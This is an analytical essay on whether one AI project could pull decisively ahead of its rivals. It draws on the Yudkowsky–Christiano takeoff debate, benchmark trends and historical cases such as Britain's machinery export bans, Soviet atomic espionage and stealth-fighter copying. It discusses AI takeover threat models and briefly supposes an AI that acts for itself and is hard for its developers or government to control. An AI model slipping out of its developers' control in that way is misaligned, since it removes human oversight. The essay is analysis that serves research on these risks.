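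Yudkowsky made a similar point about self-improvement. Christiano had written that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered that a reactor with a multiplication factor (*k*) of 0.999 is nearly identical to one with a factor of 1.001, but the reaction keeps growing only in the second. He also did not accept Christiano's explanation of the chimpanzee case. Evolution did not select for the ability to build spaceships, but it produced a brain that could eventually build them, apparently by adding relatively few genes to something like a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that some small design changes bring many abilities at once, whether or not those abilities are being selected for.

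A weaker version might succeed commercially without changing the outcome. Yudkowsky imagined a company that makes a lot of money selling superhuman translation for six months before a far more capable AI appears and everyone dies. He expected regulation and slow adoption to keep most of AI's effects out of the economic statistics, so world output could stay on its usual path until then. If he is right, Christiano's prediction about output could fail even if research inside the AI companies had advanced smoothly for years.

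Christiano thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating the break in the trend for board games, though he admitted that he didn't know the history in much detail. He suggested that such breaks might occur because large gains are easier in a field where few people have spent much money, so a well-funded company can move in and leap ahead. He expected advanced AI, by contrast, to be an industry with trillions of dollars of accumulated research behind it. By that reasoning, increased investment in AI has made this kind of jump less likely, although spending doesn't rule out a jump that comes from a new idea.

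The history of flight partly supports both positions. For their first sixteen years, aircraft made no difference to the speed of crossing the Atlantic, which is the situation Yudkowsky describes. But people had found other uses for them, and the aircraft in which Alcock and Brown crossed was a modified First World War bomber. Weaker versions of a technology can be very valuable for one purpose and worthless for another. Whether one AI project could pull decisively ahead therefore depends on whether weaker AIs would be good at the things that let rivals keep up, chiefly AI research and defence. Christiano assumes that they would be. Yudkowsky's reactor comparison suggests that, in AI research at least, a slightly weaker AI might achieve much less.

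Christiano would expect an abrupt takeoff if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research and then suddenly began to, because the delayed gains could arrive all at once. He also regarded nuclear weapons as an exception. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, he called the arguments for a discontinuity there much stronger than for any other technology. There are only a few kinds of stored energy, with a huge gap between the chemical and the nuclear, and it is hard to make a cheap, weak nuclear weapon first. His argument for gradual progress predicts little when there is no worse version worth building. We don't know whether machine intelligence has a similar gap.

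### Smooth on one measure, abrupt on another

Recent AI progress looks smooth or abrupt depending on how it is measured. The Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model. The best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. It rose only slightly faster between August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150, and September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 167.

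Scores on ARC-AGI-3 give the opposite impression. This test from the ARC Prize Foundation gives a model small interactive puzzles without explaining the rules. People can solve all of them. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. The foundation obtained that last figure with its standard software for connecting models to the test, which allows a fair comparison between models. On the same day, it recorded 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra with other software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory.

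Both sets of figures can be right. Combining many tests averages out a leap on any one of them. A new test tends to exaggerate leaps, because its designers choose tasks that existing models fail. Scores stay near zero while the underlying skills improve, then climb steeply once models start finishing the tasks, much as the transatlantic record did once aircraft had the range to make the crossing.

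The rise on ARC-AGI-3 would be hard to call a discontinuity by AI Impacts' method, because six months of results don't provide an earlier trend from which to measure a jump. The group had a milder version of this problem with AlexNet, for which it had only two earlier years of competition results. An important ability could also have jumped even though the index is smooth. The index is the better guide if an AI project's power depends on being fairly good at many things, but if it depends on crossing one threshold, such as being able to run an AI research programme without human help, a smooth average could hide when that happens.

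The index has had one clear change, in its slope. Epoch AI, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Grace found sharp changes in slope in 15 of the 38 historical trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The record for high-temperature superconductors, for example, rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before the 1987 jump and by nearly 6 degrees a year afterwards. Grace thought the connection needed checking, but if it holds, a jump often begins a period of faster progress, when a small difference between competitors can matter more.

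### Jumps in the record and leads over rivals

All these trends track the best performance in the world, whoever achieves it, so a jump in the record doesn't necessarily give one competitor a lead. Alcock and Brown moved the military-payload record forward by 351 years, but they were one of several teams preparing to fly the Atlantic in 1919, partly for a newspaper's prize. The superconductor jump set off a quick series of discoveries in similar materials, and by 1988 the record was well above the one set the year before. ARC-AGI-3's top score passed from an Anthropic model to an OpenAI one within weeks.

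A jump gives one project a large lead if the others can't soon repeat it. The atomic bomb came closer to this than most of the ten jumps, though even the US monopoly on it lasted only four years. Showing that such jumps are rare would therefore remove one way for a project to get far ahead, but a project could still do so without a jump if progress is fast enough.

*Davidson on takeoff speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, argues that a "slow" takeoff can be fast. Early AI systems speed up AI research a little and later ones do most of the research, so the last stages take far less time than the first, even without a sudden jump in capability. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano gave the example of AI doubling the speed of the whole field, then doubling it again after six months and again after another three. If the intervals kept halving, the entire series would be over within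 a year. Christiano was describing the field as a whole, but if two projects each followed that schedule three months apart, the leader would complete its fourth doubling when the other had completed only its second.

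## How industrial technology spread despite attempts to contain it

The Industrial Revolution is the main precedent for expecting AI to spread among many developers. It is a useful test because Britain, which led it, tried to contain its technology. For more than a century, Britain used laws to try to keep skilled workers and machines in the country, but other countries acquired both anyway. The length of the delay also matters, because even a short one could be decisive if AI advances much faster than cotton spinning did.

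### Britain's bans

Parliament built up the restrictions one trade at a time. In *Damming the Flood* (1977), the historian David Jeremy lists textile statutes going back to 1695. An act of 1718 set penalties for enticing skilled workers abroad. Acts passed between 1774 and 1786 covered textile and metalworking machinery, and equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather goods. In 1799 Parliament also made it an offence to entice coal miners abroad.

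The bans on machinery were broad on paper. A notice in The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, applied them to any machine or tool for making cotton, steel or iron goods, and to parts, models and plans. A captain who knowingly carried banned tools forfeited £100, and the captain of one of the King's ships also lost his post. Anyone who sued an exporter could collect half of what the exporter forfeited, so informers had a reason to come forward.

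Britain officially justified restricting machinery exports on the grounds that foreigners would use the machines to compete with British manufacturers. Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed mechanical computers, complained in *On the Exportation of Machinery* that the policy sacrificed the interests of the people who made machines.

Britain enforced its export controls poorly. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about Jeremy's research, describes smugglers loading heavy machinery at major ports and buying insurance against discovery. British officials could rarely identify offenders abroad. One exception was an energetic consul in Philadelphia, who once carried his reports to a British ship himself so that American merchants couldn't intercept them.

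Stopping people was harder still. Samuel Mearbeck got out of England with his cutlery tools, and Jeremy quotes an 1817 letter in which Mearbeck described arriving in Boston. Customs officers asked how he had left without swearing a false oath. He answered with a joke from an old satirical poem, that whoever imposes an oath makes it, not the man who takes it for convenience. They laughed and had him repeat it so they could write it down.

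Mearbeck was one of many. Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* reports evidence given to Parliament that about 16,000 British artisans arrived in France in 1822 and 1823, when the ban on their leaving was still in force. They worked in almost every industry, from iron foundries to calico printing. One of them, a cotton worker called James Lever, earned £2 a week in France, compared with 34 shillings (£1.70) at home.

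In May 1824 a committee under the MP Joseph Hume reported on both bans, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration that year but kept the one on machinery, although the Board of Trade could license exceptions. Machine builders could then legally move abroad and build the same machines they were barred from exporting without a licence. Hansard's *Exportation of machinery* records an MP complaining in 1826 that some firms could not fill £20,000 worth of orders while the most skilful machine makers were emigrating day after day. Parliament abolished the machinery ban in 1843.

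Jeremy concludes that the whole policy became steadily more contradictory and less enforceable, despite the ingenuity of the officials who ran it. But a policy that fails to prevent a transfer can still delay it. We need to look at individual transfers to see how much time Britain had before its rivals caught up.

### What Slater and Cockerill carried

Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford, in Derbyshire, in 1771. Samuel Slater served an apprenticeship nearby with Jedediah Strutt, who had been Arkwright's partner, and learned how the machines worked and how to run a mill. In 1789 he sailed to New York without drawings or models, which could have given him away. The Rhode Island merchant Moses Brown already had spinning machines modelled on Arkwright's, but nobody there could get them to work properly. Slater joined him early in 1790, rebuilt the machinery with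 the help of local craftsmen, and was spinning cotton by water power before the end of the year.

The Americans were about nineteen years behind, measured from the opening of Cromford, but they needed less than a year once Slater reached Rhode Island. Brown had already known that machine spinning was possible and had tried to copy the equipment, but he needed someone who had done it before.

William Cockerill, a Lancashire machine builder, did something similar for wool in what is now Belgium. After working in Russia and Sweden, he settled in Verviers in 1799, when the town was under French rule, and built machines for a local manufacturer to card wool (comb out the fibres) and spin it. The machines were running within a couple of years. In 1807 he opened a workshop in Liège to make machines for sale, and in 1817 his sons founded a large ironworks and engineering works at Seraing. Continental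 manufacturers could buy machines from the Cockerills instead of smuggling them out of Britain.

Slater and Cockerill both supplied *tacit knowledge*, skill that people learn by doing and that documents or machines do not capture. Grace's Guide notes that a British machine or process was often useless to a foreign buyer without skilled British or Irish workers to operate it. Continental ironworks particularly wanted puddlers, who stirred molten iron to turn it into a tougher metal. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* recounts that the French government had employed an English exile, John Holker, for several decades to obtain British tools, samples and workers. Even Holker found it hard to recruit a good dyer, because talented and well-behaved people rarely wanted to leave their country.

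Foreign employers needed emigrant workers only for a time. Holker complained that some employers abandoned a dyer once they had learned his secret. By 1824 an engineering works at Chaillot, in Paris, had only five or six English employees, because its English owner found French workers easier to manage. Once enough local people have learned a skill, the country it came from cannot take it back by stopping emigration.

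Industrial technology spread unevenly. In *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, Jeremy found that entrepreneurs in the Philadelphia region adopted only parts of the new British technology between 1770 and 1820. Markets and technical limits affected what they adopted and when, as did attempts to help or block the transfer. A rival may therefore remain behind because it has no profitable use for a technology it could obtain.

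The best way to guard a secret also changed over time. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution* cites Jeremy's account of how the crucial knowledge moved from individual craftsmen to small teams of specialists, and then into machine tools. British policy didn't keep up with the growing importance of hardware and blueprints. Much of an AI project's knowledge is already in files, which a thief can copy without persuading anyone to emigrate.

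### How long it takes to know, build and use

Brown knew that machine spinning worked before he could make it work, and American manufacturers took even longer to use it widely. Economists have since measured all of these delays for modern technologies. Their estimates range from about one year to several decades, largely because different studies measured different things.

The shortest delays are in finding out what a competitor is doing. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published results from 100 American firms. Rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop something within about 12 to 18 months, and learned the detailed nature and operation of a new product or process within about a year. A rival with this information might still be unable to build the product.

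Some of this information travels through ordinary professional contact. Von Hippel (1988), in *The Sources of Innovation*, explained that much engineering know-how is too specialised to appear in publications, so an engineer who needs it has to develop it or ask someone who has it, often at a competitor. Published research spreads more slowly by one measure. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to track ideas between American firms and finds that the most common lag is 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. A citation appears only after someone has used an idea and written about it, so these lags must overstate how long people took to hear of it.

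Building a copy takes longer than learning about the original. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, summarises a 1981 study of 48 new products that he did with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner. The products came from firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, a legal imitation cost about 65% as much as the original and took about 70% as long. The time runs from the start of the imitator's research to the day its product went on sale, and the cost includes setting up production and marketing. Rivals imitated about 60% of the patented products within four years.

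Individual products varied widely around these averages. Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that for about half the products, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% of what the original had cost. For about one in seven, it cost at least as much as the original, often because the innovator had know-how from related work that its patents didn't reveal. The results also rest partly on guesswork, since 14 of the 48 products had no imitator yet and the innovating firms estimated what copying them would involve.

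How far an imitator lags behind depends on when it starts, as well as on the 70% figure. If a product takes its inventor five years, a rival that starts on launch day will finish three and a half years behind. A rival that learns of the project after 18 months and starts at once could, by the same arithmetic, finish on the same day as the inventor. It would probably take longer than that, because part of the saving comes from studying a finished product. Even so, an early leak about a firm's plans can help a rival more than a later leak about its design.

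Competitors have also become quicker to enter new markets. *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) examined 46 major product innovations from 1887 to 1986. The gap between a product's commercial launch and the arrival of competitors fell from almost 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products launched after 1966. Because the gap ends when rivals start selling, it reflects both their ability to build the product and their judgement about whether it was worth selling. Rivals may have spent some of the 33 years waiting for a market to develop.

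Wide use takes even longer. Mansfield found that it usually took more than ten years for all the major American firms in coal, steel, railways and brewing to begin using an important new technique. The lags between countries are longer. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries and estimates that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. It also finds that newer technologies spread faster than older ones.

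The main challenge to a leading AI project would come from its closest competitor, which probably has the money, staff and equipment to copy quickly. The ten-year and 45-year figures are weak evidence about whether such a competitor can keep up, because the first is about the slowest large firm in an industry and the second averages over rich and poor countries. Mansfield noted that firms and countries that spend heavily on research tend to be among the first to adopt other people's inventions, partly because their own research helps them understand what others have done. His figures for leaks and imitation are therefore the most relevant here.

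### Technologies with many uses

Political scientists have drawn on this history to predict how AI will affect the balance of power. They usually classify AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one with many uses across the economy, such as the steam engine or electricity. Michael Horowitz argues in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power* that such technologies tend to spread relatively quickly and that being first with most uses of AI will therefore bring only a limited advantage. A technology with many uses attracts investment from many firms and countries. Most AI research comes from companies and universities, where it is harder to keep secret than in a military laboratory. Merely knowing that a competitor has made something work can also help others do it themselves.

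Horowitz contrasts AI with stealth technology, which hides aircraft from radar. Stealth has only military uses, so fewer organisations work on it and governments can keep more of the research secret. He expects specialised military AI, such as systems that help commanders manage a complex battle, to resemble stealth more closely. In an earlier article, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, he acknowledged that the cost of computing power might also limit the most advanced AI to the richest companies and countries.

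Even a country that keeps its lead in invention may not benefit most from what it invents. Britain's Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but thought of it mainly as a way to fly spotter planes for battleships. The American and Japanese navies treated the carrier as a floating airfield and overtook the British. Horowitz thinks a leading military is most at risk when it would have to reorganise to use a new technology well.

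In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that countries have gained economic power by spreading general-purpose technologies throughout their economies, more than by inventing them first or dominating the new industries. He attributes their success to a large supply of ordinary engineers and mechanics who could adapt the technology to many kinds of work. Britain had many such people during the first Industrial Revolution, and over decades they put iron machinery to use in one trade after another.

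Horowitz and Ding give different reasons to doubt that one project could pull decisively ahead. Horowitz expects rivals to copy the leader, while Ding's history suggests that the leader would struggle to turn an invention into national power unless many other people learned to use it. The second problem might be smaller for a project whose AI systems could do the engineering themselves, but somebody would still have to build the factories and persuade customers or soldiers to change how they work.

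Horowitz's conclusion about copying is also limited to narrow AI, meaning systems built to do one thing, such as a program that plays Go. He writes that a general algorithm able to write other algorithms and operate in many fields would give whoever developed it first a substantial advantage. People who argue that one project could pull decisively ahead have roughly that kind of system in mind, so his argument gives little support to the claim that an intelligence explosion would be widely shared. Today's leading language models already write software and work in many fields, so they don't fit his narrow category well either.

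### Whole economies and single organisations

Kokotajlo agreed that Britain had tried to hoard its technology and failed, but he drew nearly the opposite conclusion to the critics who cite this case against him. He thought the failure was unsurprising, because an entire economy has far more ways to leak secrets than an AI project does, and Britain would have needed to keep its secrets for 30 years or more. At the pace in Christiano's slogan, 10 to 100 times that of the Industrial Revolution, 30 years' worth of progress would take between about four months and three years, and a single organisation might be able to keep its secrets for that long.

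Britain had a larger task than an AI company does. Its officials were trying to watch every port and workshop in several industries, and they didn't know most of the people who could give the technology away. A company knows who works for it and can limit what each employee sees. Britain also had 16,000 people leave for a rival country within two years, and a company doesn't face departures on that scale.

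But Mansfield's leak figures are for individual firms, not whole economies, and they fall within Kokotajlo's range. A typical firm in the 1985 study would probably have kept a new process secret for four months, but probably not for three years. If AI developers leak at the same rate, Kokotajlo's reply works well for a takeoff a hundred times as fast as the Industrial Revolution but badly for one ten times as fast.

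A rival that learns how the leader's technology works still has to build it, which gives the leader more time. How much more depends on which steps speed up. Suppose a discovery takes the leader two years at today's pace, its details leak a year later, and a rival then needs 70% as long as the leader did. Suppose too that AI speeds up research equally for both, but leaks still take a year. The rival's delay would then be as follows.

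| Speed of research | Time before the leak | Time to build the copy | Total delay | Progress made in that time, at today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 12 months | 17 months | 29 months | 2.4 years |
| 10 times faster | 12 months | 7 weeks | 14 months | 11 years |
| 100 times faster | 12 months | 5 days | 12 months | 101 years |

When research speeds up, the rival gets its copy sooner, but the leader makes far more progress in the meantime. Nearly all of this effect comes from assuming that leaks still take a year. If leaks also became ten times faster, the rival would be only about three months behind, and the leader would have made the same 2.4 years of progress as before.

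Kokotajlo similarly expected leaks and successful spying to become only a little more frequent, because the projects would still consist of people working in ordinary companies and governments and using much the same internet. He wasn't very confident about this and said that new AI tools might make secrets either easier or harder to steal. Agarwal and Gort's results are a reason for caution, since competitors became much faster at entering new markets over the twentieth century, although that change took many decades. But if AI systems did most of a project's research, fewer people might need to know its secrets.

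The firms Mansfield studied were also mostly trying to sell what they had developed. A competitor can buy a product and take it apart. A method used only on a firm's own premises is easier to hide, but its theft is also harder to detect. Mansfield found that this difficulty in detecting theft made American firms more reluctant to send new processes abroad than new products. The major chemical companies in his study expected to use foreign subsidiaries as the main channel for 72% of projects aimed at entirely new products, but for only 17% of those aimed at entirely new processes. For most of the new processes, they planned to rely on exports instead, which let them profit from the method without sending it overseas.

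An AI project that kept its best systems for its own research would be using them in much the same way. Its competitors would have no product to examine, so they would have to learn its methods from spies or from employees who talked or changed jobs, or make the discovery themselves. If nobody made a special effort to steal its methods, the project could probably keep them secret for longer than Mansfield's averages. But a project that seemed close to dominating the world would attract such an effort, as the wartime atomic bomb programme did.

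## How the atomic bomb spread from a secret project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a closer match for a secretive AI project than Britain's attempt to protect methods that thousands of people already used. The US government paid for it, the army ran it, and many of its scientists lived and worked behind guarded fences at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Soviet intelligence had sources inside Los Alamos before anyone had tested a bomb. Even so, the Soviet Union did not test its own bomb until 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test on 16 July 1945.

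### What spies could and couldn't supply

The most important spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come to Los Alamos with a British team. In June 1945 he gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, had separately passed on information about the same design.

These reports let Soviet physicists avoid a serious mistake. Dennis explains in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that the Americans first planned to set off plutonium by firing one piece into another, as in a gun. This does not work because plutonium atoms split spontaneously so often that the explosion fizzles. Los Alamos had to develop implosion, in which shaped explosives squeeze a sphere of plutonium until it sustains a chain reaction. Its scientists weren't sure implosion would work until they tested it.

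Some of the information was public. The bombing of Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb was possible, and in 1945 the US government published an official account of the project, the Smyth Report. It contained much about the uranium bomb but little about the plutonium one. Dennis counts the chemistry and machining of plutonium among the project's real secrets.

Spies could not supply uranium or factories. The Soviet Union had mined very little uranium by 1945 and at first depended heavily on stocks its forces found in Germany. Its scientists started a small experimental reactor at the end of 1946 and a much larger one, for making plutonium, in mid-1948. They then needed another year to produce and process enough plutonium for a bomb. Dennis describes the job as building an entire nuclear industry and notes that it took slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. Soviet engineers also had to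 rediscover many of the Americans' practical methods.

The Soviet government had known about the American project for years but didn't begin a full-scale effort until August 1945, after the war with Germany. The four-year gap between the first American and Soviet tests is roughly the time it took to build the industry. Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. If that is right, it would have tested its first bomb in 1950 or 1951 without spies, and spying shortened the American lead by a fifth to a third.

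### How long other leads lasted

Bostrom bases his claim that leaders in technology races have typically been a few months to a few years ahead on a table in *Superintelligence* that covers nuclear weapons, missiles and space flight. Four of those races are listed below, with the dates on which the first three countries succeeded.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
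| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years | Britain, 1952 |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years | Britain, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months | France, 1965 |
| Person in orbit | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, February 1962 | 10 months | China, 2003 |

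These dates fit Bostrom's description, but the gaps partly depend on which tests count. The Soviet Union tested a different kind of hydrogen bomb in August 1953, nine months after the American test. The Soviet bomb got some of its energy from fusion but lacked the two-stage design that made much larger explosions practical.

The gaps also don't measure how quickly technology spreads. The United States launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union because it was already working on one, and it could not have copied the Soviet rocket in that time. A rival with its own programme may be close behind even if the leader keeps every secret. The third country was often many years behind, so the size of a lead depends heavily on whether there is one serious rival or none.

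### Knowledge that documents leave out

Soviet engineers had to rediscover American methods because much of the knowledge at Los Alamos was tacit, like the skill Samuel Slater carried to Rhode Island. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued from the history of the bomb and its designers' recollections that such knowledge is crucial to building one. They wrote that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would have been "uninvented" in an important though qualified sense. Later engineers would have to reinvent them to some extent, even if they had the old documents.

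The Manhattan Project's physicists had underestimated the engineering involved. MacKenzie and Spinardi recounted in The Independent that Eugene Wigner advised his fellow physicist Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had not foreseen.

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) reports that the United States later failed repeatedly to reproduce a warhead material, code-named Fogbank, that it had made in the 1980s, because it had kept few records of the process and almost all the experts had retired or left. Recovering the method took ten years and cost more than $90 million.

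Dennis gives another example from inside the United States. In 1952 the government set up a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, and gave its designers access to everything Los Alamos had written down. Their first two tests failed, and one explosion was too weak to knock down the tower holding the device. But Livermore was deliberately trying designs and materials very different from those of Los Alamos, so these failures are weaker evidence than a failed attempt to copy would be.

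Britain's case suggests that tacit knowledge wasn't the main obstacle. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and Fuchs went back to Britain and worked on its bomb. American law cut off Britain's access to new information in 1946, but its scientists still had their experience. The Soviet Union had to rely mostly on documents, yet it tested a bomb three years before Britain. The Soviets gave the work a higher priority and far more labour, which evidently made up for the missing experience.

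Dennis thinks a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a weapons programme but will probably make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. He also points out that skills can become easier to transfer. PCR, a method for copying DNA, once needed a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, but laboratories can now buy a machine to do it.

### Why copying a stealth fighter takes so long

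Gilli and Gilli argue that advanced weapons have become much harder to copy since the early twentieth century. An imitator needs its own factories, laboratories and experienced staff, as well as the leader's know-how. Both have become harder to get as weapons have become more complicated. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million.

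Small errors matter more in such machines. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. The knowledge needed to avoid these errors is also spread among more people. About 50 engineers designed the F-117, the first stealth attack aircraft, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a single defector could reveal only a small part of what a rival needs. Gilli and Gilli cite the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who wrote that knowledge can hardly be stolen if it cannot be written down.

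Their main example is China's attempt to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. China began work on a comparable aircraft in the late 1990s, with advantages including foreign investment, joint ventures with Western companies and extensive cyber espionage. Twenty years later, its J-20 was still inferior. Germany, by contrast, had matched Britain's revolutionary battleship *Dreadnought* within three to five years. In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, Mauro Gilli said that China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade, yet its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests and its engineers couldn't find out why.

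Robert Farley, a professor who writes on military technology, criticised this argument in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019). He accepted it for stealth but not for weapons in general. Many countries could build cruise missiles, ballistic missiles or even nuclear weapons, and whether they do depends largely on whether they choose to spend the money. He also thought *Dreadnought* was a poor comparison because it mostly combined existing technologies in a new way. Guided bombs and missiles are a closer modern equivalent, and China has mastered those better than stealth. He noted that Gilli and Gilli say little about countries selling weapons or helping one another build them, which may spread technology more effectively than spying.

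Farley had also pointed out that China was second only to the United States in stealth. Gilli and Gilli replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that being second may be worth little, because a fighter with slightly worse stealth can be detected from further away. They also stressed how long stealth had taken to spread, even though a Soviet physicist had published the theory behind it in 1962 and Russia and China had examined an F-117 that Serbia shot down in 1999.

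Commentators still disagree about how far China has caught up. Asia Times' *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (2025) suggests that the J-20 may be as visible to radar as the Super Hornet, an American fighter that is not a true stealth aircraft. The National Interest's *China's J-20 Fighter Is Now a 'Clear Threat' to the F-22 Raptor* argues that China can now mass-produce advanced aircraft. Both are opinion pieces, and the most important performance data are secret. But China clearly remained behind for well over a decade, despite enormous effort and a great deal of stolen information.

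### Whether the American monopoly was decisive

The American nuclear monopoly is the obvious candidate for a technological lead in modern history that amounted to a decisive strategic advantage, but participants in Grace's reading group disagreed about whether it did. One thought the United States could have attacked Soviet cities with its first few bombs, made more while the Soviet Union was recovering, and dominated the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a very large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so it could probably have survived losing a few more cities, and that it might have responded by occupying the rest of Europe.

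The size of the American arsenal supports the sceptic for most of the period. Declassified figures give 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Crews had to assemble each bomb from parts before using it. Only propeller-driven bombers could deliver them, and most of these needed bases near the Soviet Union. By the late 1940s the bombers would also have faced jet fighters.

In May 1949 an American military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated the effects of a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. It did not expect the attack alone to make the Soviet Union surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. The United States therefore probably could not have conquered the Soviet Union quickly, let alone the world, and it lost its monopoly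 on atomic bombs just as its stockpile was becoming large.

Some prominent people wanted to exploit the monopoly while it lasted. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design the plutonium bomb, thought war with the Soviet Union was inevitable and favoured attacking before it had a nuclear arsenal. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening war to make the Soviet government accept international control of atomic energy. Preventing a rival from building a bomb might have required a smaller advantage than conquering that rival. But American intelligence knew little about where the Soviet nuclear plants were, and an ultimatum would have worked only if Soviet leaders believed the threat.

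The US government had other reasons for restraint. Killing millions of people in a country that hadn't attacked would have been very hard to justify to the American public and US allies. Some American planners also saw little need to hurry because they expected the Soviet Union to take 10 to 20 years to build a bomb. A leader that overestimates its lead in this way may wait too long to use it.

Grace observed that even if the United States could have dominated the world, a small group within the bomb project would have found it hard to do so. Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, recall that a group of nuclear scientists in Chicago wrote the Franck Report, which urged the government not to use the bomb militarily, but the government used it anyway. An AI company might build a system that gives a decisive advantage and then lose control of it to its government,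 although an AI that could act for itself would be harder to take over than a bomb.

### Would AI spread faster than the bomb?

In 2019, when several people were calling for a crash programme to build advanced AI, Martin and Halina compared the idea with the Manhattan Project. They doubted such a programme would work, because the Manhattan Project had depended on unusual circumstances that AI lacked. These differences also affect how quickly a rival could catch up.

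By 1942, physicists had worked out the main principles of nuclear fission and published them, so most of the Manhattan Project's secrets concerned engineering. Martin and Halina argue that nobody understands the principles of intelligence in the same way. If one AI project discovered something fundamental, its rivals might not know where to look for it, so the discovery might spread more slowly. But developers have so far made rapid progress without that understanding, mostly by building on the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017.

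The bomb project also had an unmistakable goal. Everyone at Los Alamos knew after the first test that they had succeeded, and the rest of the world found out when Hiroshima was bombed. General AI has no agreed test, so rivals might not realise that a secretive project had made a breakthrough.

Differences in staffing favour a faster spread of AI knowledge than of knowledge about the bomb. Many of the world's best physicists had fled from Europe to the United States in the 1930s, and the war allowed the government to bring them together and impose strict secrecy. AI researchers mostly work for competing companies, which can hire one another's staff. They are also under less pressure to accept secrecy. The Manhattan Project's scientists feared that Nazi Germany would build a bomb first, although Dennis notes that Germany had decided against a comparable project. Martin and Halina saw no similar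 fear driving AI research in 2019, though governments could impose much stricter secrecy if they came to see AI as a comparable threat.

Martin and Halina's comparison has aged worst on cost. The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion, about $30 billion in 2019 prices, and they thought nobody was close to spending that much on a single AI project. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reports that the four companies plan to spend about 24 times that amount on buildings and equipment in one year. Not all of it is for AI, but the companies compete with one another, so a leading project would have rivals that could afford to try to catch up.

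Martin and Halina preferred to compare AI with the electricity grid, which private companies built piecemeal and governments later regulated. That comparison, like Horowitz's account of general-purpose technologies, suits the many uses of existing AI systems better than it suits a system that can do research.

Another difference, not on their list, is that the bomb was a physical object. Fuchs could only describe the bomb to Moscow, and most of the Soviet delay came from having to produce the plutonium. Someone who steals a trained AI model gets an equally good working copy, provided they have enough chips to run it. This should make theft much more useful to an AI project's rivals than it was to the Soviet Union. But the leader benefits from easy copying too. The United States needed four years to build 170 bombs, whereas an AI project with enough chips could put thousands of copies of a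 new system to work almost as soon as training finished. A lead of a few months might therefore matter more in AI than it did in nuclear weapons.

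## How capability passes between AI developers

An AI developer that has fallen behind can catch up without stealing anything. It can read the leader's papers, hire its staff, or rediscover a method once it knows the method exists. It can also train on answers from the leader's model, or download a model another company has given away. It must still get the computer chips it needs to use what it has learned.

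### Papers, staff and rediscovery

AI developers get ideas from each other's published research. OpenAI built its first GPT model on Google's transformer and released it a year after Google published the design. OpenAI still had to find its own training text and chips and do its own engineering.

Ideas also spread from smaller companies to larger ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether companies with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power can compete with them. One difficulty is that richer rivals can also use the efficiency methods that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published. If both sides gain equally, a tenfold gap in computing power remains tenfold. Some ideas even favour the richer side, such as the transformer, which brings larger savings in bigger training runs.

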